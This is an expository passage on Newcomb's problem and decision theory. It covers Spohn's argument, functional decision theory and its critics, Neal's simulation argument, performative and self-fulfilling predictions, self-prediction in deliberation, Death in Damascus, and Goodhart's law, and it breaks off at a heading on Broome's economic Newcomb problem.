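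The smoking lesion is also a problem for Price. The woman who is only 80% sure of her urge to smoke still finds smoking correlated with cancer when she deliberates. If every correlation that survives in deliberation were causal, smoking would be a cause of cancer for her and would stop being one once she became surer of her feelings. Price wants evidentialists to agree with causalists in realistic cases, so he needs a reason to discount her correlation while keeping the player's.

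### Deciding before the prediction

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. Unlike Price, he did not propose a new account of causation. His argument depends on where the decision belongs in the graph:

```
choice  ←  decision situation  →  prediction  →  contents of opaque box
```

The decision situation is the state of mind from which the act follows, including the player's beliefs, her values and her view of the options. The graph has the same shape as the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, in which a standard causalist intervenes on the choice. Spohn places the decision earlier, in the state that causes both the choice and the prediction. CDT then values the two options exactly as EDT does, but the advantage of one-boxing comes from the decision's causal influence on the prediction.

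A difficulty arises if a player hears about the game only after the predictor has filled the boxes. As Neal reports the argument, Spohn thinks the player has still decided beforehand, because thinking about the question only reveals a view she already held without realising it. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. In his version of the problem, players have pencil and paper and plenty of time to do this after the boxes are filled.

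Spohn could reply that the earlier state also determined how the player would reconsider. But Neal points out that a choice may depend on whether the player happens to remember something, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. If the decision situation includes all the causes of such events, it is much more than a latent view about boxes, and it is hard to see how the player could settle it by deciding. If it leaves those causes out, her final choice can depart from it, and the part of her thinking that changes the choice comes too late to affect the prediction.

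The argument would still fail if people had no time for second thoughts. In 2013 Slezak suggested a predictor who uses an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before people become aware of them. In that game the decision might well precede the prediction. Neal calls such a short interval ridiculous, because the two theories conflict only if people can deliberate after the boxes are filled. Any thinking before then might influence the prediction, in which case CDT could also recommend one-boxing.

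Causalists accept part of Spohn's conclusion. Under CDT, a player should bind herself to taking one box if she can do so before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, but she would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing would not affect her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision. A causalist can reply that the problems differ only while the player can still influence the predictor.

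### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares name Spohn among those who had similar ideas, but in their functional decision theory (FDT) the decision does not need to come before the prediction. They treat a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function, a fixed rule that turns beliefs and goals into an act. A mathematical function has no date, so it does not have to exist before the predictor does. The chooser asks which output of this function would lead to the best results, taking into account every place where something computes or models it.

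Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, because both displays depend on the same sum. Neither calculator influences the other, and the match does not require a shared history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one here would not have changed the colour of the other.

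In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the player's decision procedure, so its output affects both the choice and the prediction:

```
choice  ←  output of the player's procedure  →  prediction  →  contents of opaque box
```

FDT evaluates each option by intervening on the output of the player's decision procedure. With a 99% accurate predictor, setting the output to "one box" makes the million 99% likely, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of 990,000 dollars, and two-boxing 11,000. The player thinks that if her procedure had led to two-boxing, a predictor with a good model of it would have foreseen that and left the box empty. She may think this even when she expects to take one box and is therefore almost certain that the million is there. She does not believe that she is sending a signal into the past.

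The graph for the smoking lesion is different, because nothing there models the smoker's reasoning:

```
output of the smoker's procedure  →  smoking  ←  lesion  →  cancer
```

Changing the output changes whether she smokes but not whether she has the lesion, so her risk of cancer stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more exact version in which the lesion makes people like smoking and a person cannot tell whether she likes it. Someone with the lesion uses a procedure that values smoking at 1,000 dollars, and someone without it uses a procedure that gives smoking a slightly negative value. If the chance of having the lesion is p, there is a probability p that the first procedure controls what she does. Setting its output to "smoke" is therefore worth 1,000 × p dollars more than setting it to "abstain", or 200 dollars more if p is 20%. FDT recommends smoking and one-boxing by the same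 rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on this result. They call the lesion problem badly confused and think it is unfair to EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They prefer a case in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her a million dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of these conditions holds:

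- there are no termites, and she will pay
- there are termites, and she will not pay

Once she has the letter, her paying would mean that there are no termites, so under EDT she pays. Noticing her own feelings would not help her as it helps the smoker, because the letter itself creates the correlation. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Under FDT she considers what would happen if her procedure led her to pay when such letters arrive, and what would happen if it led her to refuse. The chance of termites is the same in both cases, and paying costs 1,000 dollars whenever the letter arrives, so she refuses. She also refuses under CDT.

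Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that FDT also succeeds where CDT's advice is unstable, as when someone tries to flee from Death. A follower of FDT assumes that Death has modelled her decision procedure and will be waiting wherever she goes, so she can at least save the cost of the journey by staying where she is.

### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

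FDT requires people to imagine something mathematically impossible. If a function gives "one box" for a certain input, it could not have given "two boxes" for that input, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they consider this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although its being false may also be impossible.

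The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal, thinks the comparison with mathematics weakens their case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he observes that mathematicians suppose a falsehood to derive a contradiction from it. By that standard, anything follows from supposing that the function had a different output. If the function had led to two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. FDT needs a way to keep the first consequence and reject the others. Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by considering what would happen if the chooser were the kind of person who takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility.

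Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a theory that avoids impossible suppositions in a similar way. It keeps CDT's causal idea of dependence but applies it to the chooser's policy, on which predictors and simulations base what they do. A policy can have causes and effects, but it can affect a prediction only if it exists before the prediction is made, so Neal's objection to Spohn arises for this theory too.

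Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics that CDT also involves an impossible supposition. They say a causalist imagines the player's hand taking one box while her decision procedure still selects two, which is like imagining a working calculator that gives the wrong answer. Schwarz responds that when causalists ask what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, they can imagine that her procedure led her to do so and that the predictor was wrong about her. This scenario is possible because predictors in the standard problem sometimes make mistakes. Schwarz's reply removes what would otherwise be a strong argument that causalists are already committed to something like FDT.

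Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT's recommendation looks absurd. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, even though he already exists and not having them would not change that.

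William MacAskill describes a more dramatic case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because a simulation of her chose the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note explaining this. FDT recommends the left box because, if her decision procedure led to that choice, the simulation would almost certainly have made it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save 100 dollars. CDT and EDT both recommend the right box because she can see the bomb.

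The bomb case is an extreme version of the transparent Newcomb problem, in which FDT recommends leaving $1,000 behind even when the player can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that recommendation and defend it by pointing to the results that people who follow such a policy can expect. That defence concerns how to judge a decision theory, but FDT also needs an account of which predictions depend on the chooser's procedure.

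### Telling a model from a correlate

A predictor can succeed without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor asks only about nationality. Another predictor might paint the transparent box the player's favourite colour, knowing she will find that box hard to leave behind. The realistic predictors that Neal describes also work from group membership. None of these predictors runs the player's decision procedure or has anything like a copy of it, so on the most natural reading FDT treats their correlations with the choice as merely statistical, like the one in the smoking lesion, and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that people who favour one-boxing did not seem to care whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method.

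Defenders of FDT might accept this result, as the researcher Abram Demski suggested in a comment on MacAskill's essay. FDT would then recommend one-boxing only when the predictor has a model of the right kind. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's original appeal, but the position is at least consistent and agrees with the idea that a predictor differs from a lesion because the predictor follows the player's reasoning.

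It is harder to say what counts as the right kind of model. MacAskill starts with a physical condition that makes people likely to one-box and also, by some separate route, puts money in the box. This condition is equivalent to a lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an agent notices the condition, infers that the player will take one box, and fills the box, FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing, because someone is now making a prediction. Yet the agent might barely understand what she is doing, and one can imagine a long series of cases between the simple physical process and the expert predictor. At some point in that series, a tiny change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

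Some of this sharpness disappears once the chooser is unsure how the predictor works. Suppose a predictor goes by nationality for most players but runs an exact model of a randomly chosen few. If m is the share of players whom she models, then changing the output of a player's procedure changes the probability of the million by m. FDT recommends one-boxing when

1,000,000 × m > 1,000

that is, when she models more than one player in a thousand. A sudden change of advice at such a threshold is no stranger than EDT's change at an accuracy of 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. But the calculation assumes that we already know which of the predictor's methods count as modelling the player, and MacAskill's series of cases calls exactly this into question.

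MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether the predictor has run the player's procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours in different notation. The physical process is the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that the function a device computes depends on how people interpret its inputs and outputs. Whether the predictor has run the player's procedure would then also depend on interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

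A good theory of when a physical process carries out a computation could answer this objection. MacAskill replies that most such theories count very many processes as running very many computations at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the player's procedure, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that working out from observation what depends on a procedure is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that the correlation between a person's act and that of a twin who reasons identically is not spurious. This is plausible for an exact twin, and most one-boxers would probably accept it for a detailed simulation. When the predictor is an ordinary forecaster who knows something about a person's character and how she thinks, FDT gives no definite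 advice until its defenders solve the problem of working out what depends on a procedure.

### A chooser who may be the simulation

Neal argues that an exact simulation would make FDT unnecessary, because CDT would then recommend taking only one box. He thinks group membership and similar attributes allow a predictor only limited accuracy. To be right about 99.99% of players, the predictor would have to foresee the choices of people whose thoughts vary a great deal as they deliberate, and account for the effects of stray memories and broken pencils. Neal sees no way to do this except by measuring a player's brain in great detail and simulating her thoughts and surroundings.

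He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. An accurate simulation of the player would then be conscious and have experiences indistinguishable from hers. A player deciding which boxes to take therefore cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation.

```
simulated choice  →  prediction  →  contents of the real opaque box
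```

If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the boxes are filled and causes the prediction. Taking one box then puts a million dollars in the real box. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs 1,000 dollars. Let s be her probability of being the simulation. By CDT's calculation, she should take one box when

1,000,000 × s > 1,000 × (1 − s)

which holds if s is above about 0.1%. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by 499,500 dollars on average. The causation here runs forwards in time, and the argument uses no special notion of dependence.

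Neal made a shorter version of the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues along the same lines in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He calls the prediction "you-complete", by analogy with a term for the hardest problems in a class, whose solution would solve all the others. He thinks a machine that could reliably predict this choice would have to contain a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the player.

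The argument needs several assumptions. The player has to care how much money the real participant receives, even if she is a simulation who will never spend it. Accurate prediction must also require a conscious simulation, and Neal does not rule out every shortcut that might predict a choice without reproducing the thoughts behind it. Such a simulation would need technology far beyond anything now available. Under classical physics, one could in principle measure a brain as precisely as necessary, but quantum physics does not allow perfect copying of an unknown state, so some errors might be unavoidable. Neal finds that if the simulations were unreliable and the predictor ran several, a player might do best to choose at random.

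One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the player is not sure that she is choosing after the boxes are filled. Neal is willing to accept this objection, and would then say that Newcomb's problem is impossible with a near-perfect predictor. That leaves only cases with less accurate predictors, where he recommends taking both boxes.

Under both Neal's view and FDT, a player should take only one box when the predictor runs a conscious simulation of her, but the reasons differ. If the predictor's model is just as accurate but has no experiences, a conscious player can be sure that she is the real participant, and Neal would tell her to take both boxes. Under FDT she should still take only one, because the model follows her decision procedure whether or not it is conscious.

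## When a prediction does cause the behaviour

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps the forecast secret until the player has chosen, so its content cannot influence the choice. Many other forecasts about people are public. If people hear a forecast and change what they do as a result, the forecast is one of the causes of their behaviour.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it cannot pay its debts. They rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. His main concern was racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers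 out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, short of other jobs, then accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike.

A forecast can also defeat itself, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. If a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. When forecasts affect outcomes, a forecaster's record is a poor guide to how much the forecaster knew. Anyone who spread the rumour about the bank could cite its collapse as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived without the rumour.

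### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made accurate economic forecasting impossible. Two 1954 papers reached a more hopeful conclusion, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the result both papers share.

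Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast f, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so if R is continuous, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

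Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week, and the share who actually do so is

R(f) = 0.1 + 0.6 × f

| Forecast | Customers who withdraw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 70% |

Setting R(f) equal to f gives 0.4 × f = 0.1, so only a forecast of 25% comes true. The outcome starts at 25% and moves 60% of the way towards the forecast the newspaper prints. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a model of the same form, in which the outcome moves part of the way towards the forecast.

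A newspaper that did not know the formula could find the right forecast by trial and error if the same situation kept recurring. If it began with 0% and then always forecast the previous outcome, its forecasts would be 0%, 10%, 16%, 19.6%, 21.8% and so on, approaching 25%.

The result shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding it requires knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If the bank's customers trusted the newspaper only half as much, so that the 0.6 became 0.3, a forecast of 25% would lead to withdrawals of 17.5%, and the correct forecast would be about 14.3%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even under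 otherwise favourable conditions, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

There may be no accurate forecast if people's response to the forecast is discontinuous. Suppose 80% of drivers use a certain road if the forecast is that fewer than 50% will, and 20% use it otherwise. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other is too high.

There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank where the probability of a run depends on the published forecast p as follows:

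R(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run on the bank would each be accurate once published. The 60% forecast is unstable, because a newspaper that started slightly above it and kept correcting its forecast would end up at 90%, while one that started slightly below would end up at 10%. An honest forecaster who publishes one of the three is also choosing how likely a run is, and accuracy is no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

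### True forecasts and useful ones

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning, which had mostly assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the pattern of data that results from using a model with settings θ. They note that using the model is an intervention, so D(θ) describes the data we would see under do(θ).

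If Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data with pattern D, there are two ways for a model to be good:

- stable: θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)), so no other model would do better on the data that this one produces
- optimal: θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), so no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce

The bank run shows how these differ. Suppose the newspaper checks its forecast against each customer, counting a withdrawal as 1 and no withdrawal as 0, and averages the squared errors. If it forecasts 25%, then 25% of customers withdraw and the average is 0.1875. If it forecasts 0%, then 10% withdraw and the average is 0.10, the lowest any forecast can achieve. The false forecast scores better because it keeps most customers calm, and calm customers are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

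The forecast of 0% is optimal but not stable. After seeing 10% of customers withdraw, the newspaper would want to raise its forecast, and each correction would cause more withdrawals until both figures reached 25%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if changes to the model do not change the data too much and the measure of error is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models produce the worst possible performance.

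The same gap affects people who pay for forecasts. Proper scoring rules are payment schemes that reward experts for reporting what they believe, as long as the report cannot influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the report can influence the outcome, the one with the highest expected score is generally not one that comes true. In the bank run, an expert seeking the highest score would forecast 0% while believing that 10% would withdraw.

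Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. On the road with no correct forecast, a traffic service could choose at random between announcing 49.9% and 50.1%. Both its forecasts and the share of drivers who used the road would then average 50%. Perdomo proves that, however people react, a forecaster can find predictions that match outcomes on average and pass a much wider range of statistical tests. The forecaster needs to observe what happens after each announcement, but doesn't need to know in advance how people will respond.

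Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all these tests and still be the worst available. Suppose an event always has the probability that the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is then correct but doesn't help anyone predict whether the event will happen, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would be right every time. Matching the facts therefore cannot be a forecaster's only aim when the forecasts influence the outcome.

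*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers what a forecaster can learn from data that the forecasts have already changed. It uses the example of an app whose existing users react to its predictions, and asks how much those users reveal about future ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the data make a bad model look good. The paper shows a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

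*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates performative prediction to Goodhart's law but denies that it is just a new name for the same idea. It differs from causal Goodhart, where the proxy has no influence on the goal, because a public forecast does influence the outcome. Sometimes people make a forecast for that purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. If a doctor's warning leads a patient to avoid the illness, the forecast turns out to be wrong but has served its purpose.

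### Reading a sealed prediction as a cause

In the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor's forecast determines what is in the opaque box but does not cause the player's choice. A player who thinks "if it predicted that I would take one box, then I will have to" is treating a sealed forecast like a public one. She would have the same information and thoughts whichever forecast the predictor had made. Her belief that a predictor exists can influence her, but that belief does not depend on what it predicted.

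*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measures how much that belief can influence people's choices. The experiment offered people one box that always held a dollar and another that held either three dollars or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI system had predicted their choice, and that the second box held three dollars only if the system had predicted they would take that box alone. Others were told that a random device had decided what was in it. In one study, 41% of the AI group took only the second box, compared with 26% of the random group. In a larger study, the figures were 42–45% and about 15%.

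No AI had predicted anything, so the content of a prediction cannot explain the difference. Naito and Shirado suggest that hearing about the AI moved people towards evidential reasoning, but their own figures make it doubtful that people were following EDT. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time, and participants in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. Participants who one-boxed also did not have noticeably more faith in the AI than those who took both boxes.

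In a further study, participants played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction and the result after each. When the system always predicted two-boxing, the second box was always empty, and fewer people chose it alone as the rounds went on. The predictions became more accurate although the system had learned nothing, which Naito and Shirado call self-fulfilling. The predictions did affect behaviour here, because they left the box empty and seeing this influenced participants' choices in later rounds. The sealed prediction for a given round still had no effect on the choice made in that round.

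Even if the forecast did influence the choice, this would not help the case for one-boxing. Suppose the predictor's forecast somehow gave players an impulse to act as predicted:

```
choice  ←  prediction  →  contents of opaque box
```

If the prediction caused the choice, it would be a common cause of the choice and the money, just as the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Taking one box would be a symptom of a favourable prediction, not a way to get one.

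### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the prediction can influence the choice because the player sees what the predictor has done. In the usual version, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the player would take just one box after seeing the million there.

```
decision rule  →  prediction  →  visible contents  →  choice

decision rule  →  choice
```

Suppose a player sees the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because that gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT also recommends taking both here, although it recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque. Once she sees the million, she is certain it is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents.

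Under FDT, she leaves the thousand behind, because she evaluates the rule that the predictor examined. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the rule "take one box if the million is there, and both if it is not" has an expected value of

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars

while the rule "always take both" is worth

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars

Both figures are averages over what she might have seen. A defender of CDT or EDT can accept them and object that she has now seen the million, so a calculation that gives weight to an empty box leaves out something she knows. FDT's defenders reply that a player who reasons this way will rarely see the million.

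The earlier results on public forecasts also apply here. A simpler predictor might fill or empty the box to announce a forecast, wanting only that the forecast come true. If the player always takes both boxes, only a forecast of two-boxing comes true. A player who follows the first rule above takes only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, so either forecast comes true. A contrary player takes both boxes when she sees the million and only the empty box when she does not, so every visible forecast is false. Her choice has no intermediate values, so Simon's argument from continuity does not apply. The usual version of the problem avoids this difficulty because the predictor forecasts only what the player would do if she saw a full box.

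### Predicting one's own choice

The forecast that reaches a person making a choice can also be her own. Some philosophers think she cannot predict her choice while she is deliberating. Isaac Levi summed up this thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts the person is choosing between.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1929 essay *General Propositions and Causality*. Ramsey wrote that a person's present action is, for her, an "ultimate contingency". Other people may treat her act as a sign of what happened earlier, and she may do so herself later. But he thought that while she is deciding, her act bears only on the future.

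One argument for the thesis starts from the fact that philosophers often measure how confident someone is in a proposition by the price she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a party, and someone offers her a bet that costs 9 dollars and pays 10 if she goes. She can make sure of winning by going. If she already prefers to go, she will accept at any price below 10 dollars. If she prefers to stay at home, she will accept only if the one-dollar gain outweighs that preference. In both cases, the price she would pay doesn't reveal how likely she thought she was to go.

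Levi also argued that predicting one's own choices would make standards of rationality empty. If a woman is certain that she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she must give every other option a probability of zero. Levi thought she could not then regard them as options, so standards of rationality would have nothing to rule out.

James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the betting argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief. If offering someone a bet changes what she wants to do, the bet is a bad way to measure her confidence, but she may still have some degree of confidence. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both the betting argument and the argument that probabilities for one's own actions would be useless in making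 the choice. He concluded that deliberation leaves room for self-prediction. The uselessness argument is weaker than the betting argument, since people have many beliefs that play no part in a given decision.

Levi's argument about rationality is stronger, but it applies only to people who are certain that they will choose rationally. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that she will give in to temptation can regard giving in as an open option. Even if she is certain that she will refuse a bribe, she still seems able to take it.

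Alan Hájek defended self-prediction more fully in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), where he argues that people can rationally assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate. One reason to agree is that someone without probabilities for her options would also lack probabilities for many things that depend on them. If a commuter has no opinion about how likely she is to drive rather than take the train, and driving is much faster, she can hardly have a definite opinion about how likely she is to be home by six. Yet people seem able to make such estimates before they have decided how to travel.

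### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman's account of intention explains why predicting one's own act feels different from predicting the weather. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), he argues that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, and that it tends to be self-fulfilling because people want to act in ways they understand and expect. If a woman is deciding whether to go for a walk or stay in, she will do whichever she concludes she will do, so her evidence beforehand doesn't have to favour either conclusion. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. Joyce draws on the same idea to explain how someone can have beliefs about her own decisions and still regard herself as free.

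Her position is like that of a forecaster whose announcements always come true. Any forecast she makes will be accurate, so she has to choose between them on other grounds. This describes choosing whether to go for a walk well, but it fits less well when habit or fear is strong. A smoker who concludes that she will never smoke again may become more likely to stop without being certain to, much as a forecast of no withdrawals reduces a bank run without preventing it.

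Velleman's account therefore supports part of Ramsey and Levi's view, that a deliberating person does not have to discover what she will do by studying her past behaviour as an observer would. But on Velleman's account she still has a belief about her act, whereas Levi and Spohn thought she should have none.

### Death in Damascus

Under CDT, a self-forecast can also defeat itself. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in their paper on the two kinds of expected utility. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already written down which city to visit, based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he survives only if he is not in the city Death chose.

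Suppose that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, that survival is worth 100 to him, and that the journey costs 1. Let x be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then

0.9 × x + 0.1 × (1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8 × x

and CDT gives

- staying: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8 × x) = 10 + 80 × x
- going: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8 × x) − 1 = 89 − 80 × x

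If he is sure that he will stay, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 89, so he should go. If he is sure that he will go, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 90, so he should stay. CDT's advice therefore reverses as soon as he expects to follow it. The case has the same structure as the road with no correct forecast, because CDT's recommendation switches cities when x passes about 49.4%.

At that point, both options are worth 49.5, and Joyce and Frank Arntzenius hold that his deliberation can end there. But he also believes there is a 90% chance that Death will be waiting in whichever city he ends up in, so 49.5 seems too high. A causalist can answer that the man is right to value the options using his present uncertainty about where Death is, because his choice will not move Death.

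The self-forecast did not matter in Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours two-boxing however likely the million is. Joyce is right that CDT's formula contains no term for the probability of the act. In Damascus, however, CDT cannot recommend a city until the man has some probability that Death is in Aleppo. If he also accepts Death's 90% accuracy for each city, that probability fixes x. If he has no value for x, he can conclude only that the probability of Death being in Aleppo is between 10% and 90%, a range that includes values favouring each city. If Levi and Spohn are right, CDT may therefore be unable to recommend either city.

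EDT values staying at 10 and going at 9, so it recommends staying. These values are the same for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so his forecast of his own choice does not change the recommendation. FDT also recommends staying.

The crowding-out thesis still raises a problem for EDT, because the usual definition of a conditional probability is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

If the chooser has no probability for her act A, the right-hand side is undefined. Evidentialists who accept the thesis would have to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from this ratio. Some axiom systems for probability already do this, and Hájek has argued for it on other grounds.

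They would also have to describe the predictor carefully. On Levi's reading of "right 90% of the time", a player who wants to work out the chance of a million given one-boxing also has to know how often the predictor expects one-boxing. In the earlier example, the predictor expected it of one player in ten, which implies that 18% of players one-box. A player who applies this 18% figure to herself has predicted her own choice, which the thesis says she cannot do while she deliberates. She avoids this only if her information directly gives the chance of a million for each choice, as in the standard version.

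Ramsey's remark, taken literally, would have a much larger effect on EDT. If a person's present act is not a sign of the past for her, the million is equally likely given either choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. But having no probability for her act does not imply that the act is no sign of the past for her. A player might have no opinion about how likely she is to take one box and still believe, because of the predictor's record, that the million is probably there if she does.

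## Whether the correlation survives being acted on

A predictor's record and the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion story are both based on other people's behavior. EDT requires a probability that holds for the person now choosing, who knows about the correlation and is thinking of acting on it. Goodhart's law suggests that the correlation may not hold for her, because it was observed among people who were not trying to use it.

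### Monetary policy and surprise

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he formulated his law. In data from the 1960s, economists had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, national income and interest rates. This relationship suggested that the Bank could control the growth of money by changing interest rates. After a reform in 1971 let banks compete more freely for deposits, the amount of money grew much faster than that relationship implied.

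The economist Robert Lucas gave a general explanation for such failures, now called the Lucas critique, in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. The equations that economists estimate from past data describe how people behaved under the policies of the time, and that behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do. If the government changes its policy, people's expectations and behaviour will change too, so the old equations will give the wrong forecast.

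One of Lucas's targets was the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A 1978 essay from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, explains why a government cannot rely on this pattern. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2% and agree to a 2% pay rise. If the government then creates money and prices rise by 5%, firms' revenues grow faster than their wage bills, and they hire more people. But if the workers had expected 5% inflation, they would have asked for a 5% pay rise, and firms would have had no extra profit to pursue. Lenders who expect inflation likewise ask for higher interest, which removes the cheap credit that was supposed to encourage investment. On this account, expanding the money supply raises employment only if people don't expect the inflation it causes.

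One objection is that wage contracts can last three years, which gives a policy time to work. The essay answers that unions fooled once will ask for shorter contracts, or for wages tied to the cost of living, as many American unions had begun to do. This is a good reason to think a government cannot keep fooling people in the same way, but it does not show that the policy has no effect in the meantime. Most economists now think wages and prices adjust slowly enough for monetary policy to affect employment for a while.

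### Broome's economic Newcomb problem

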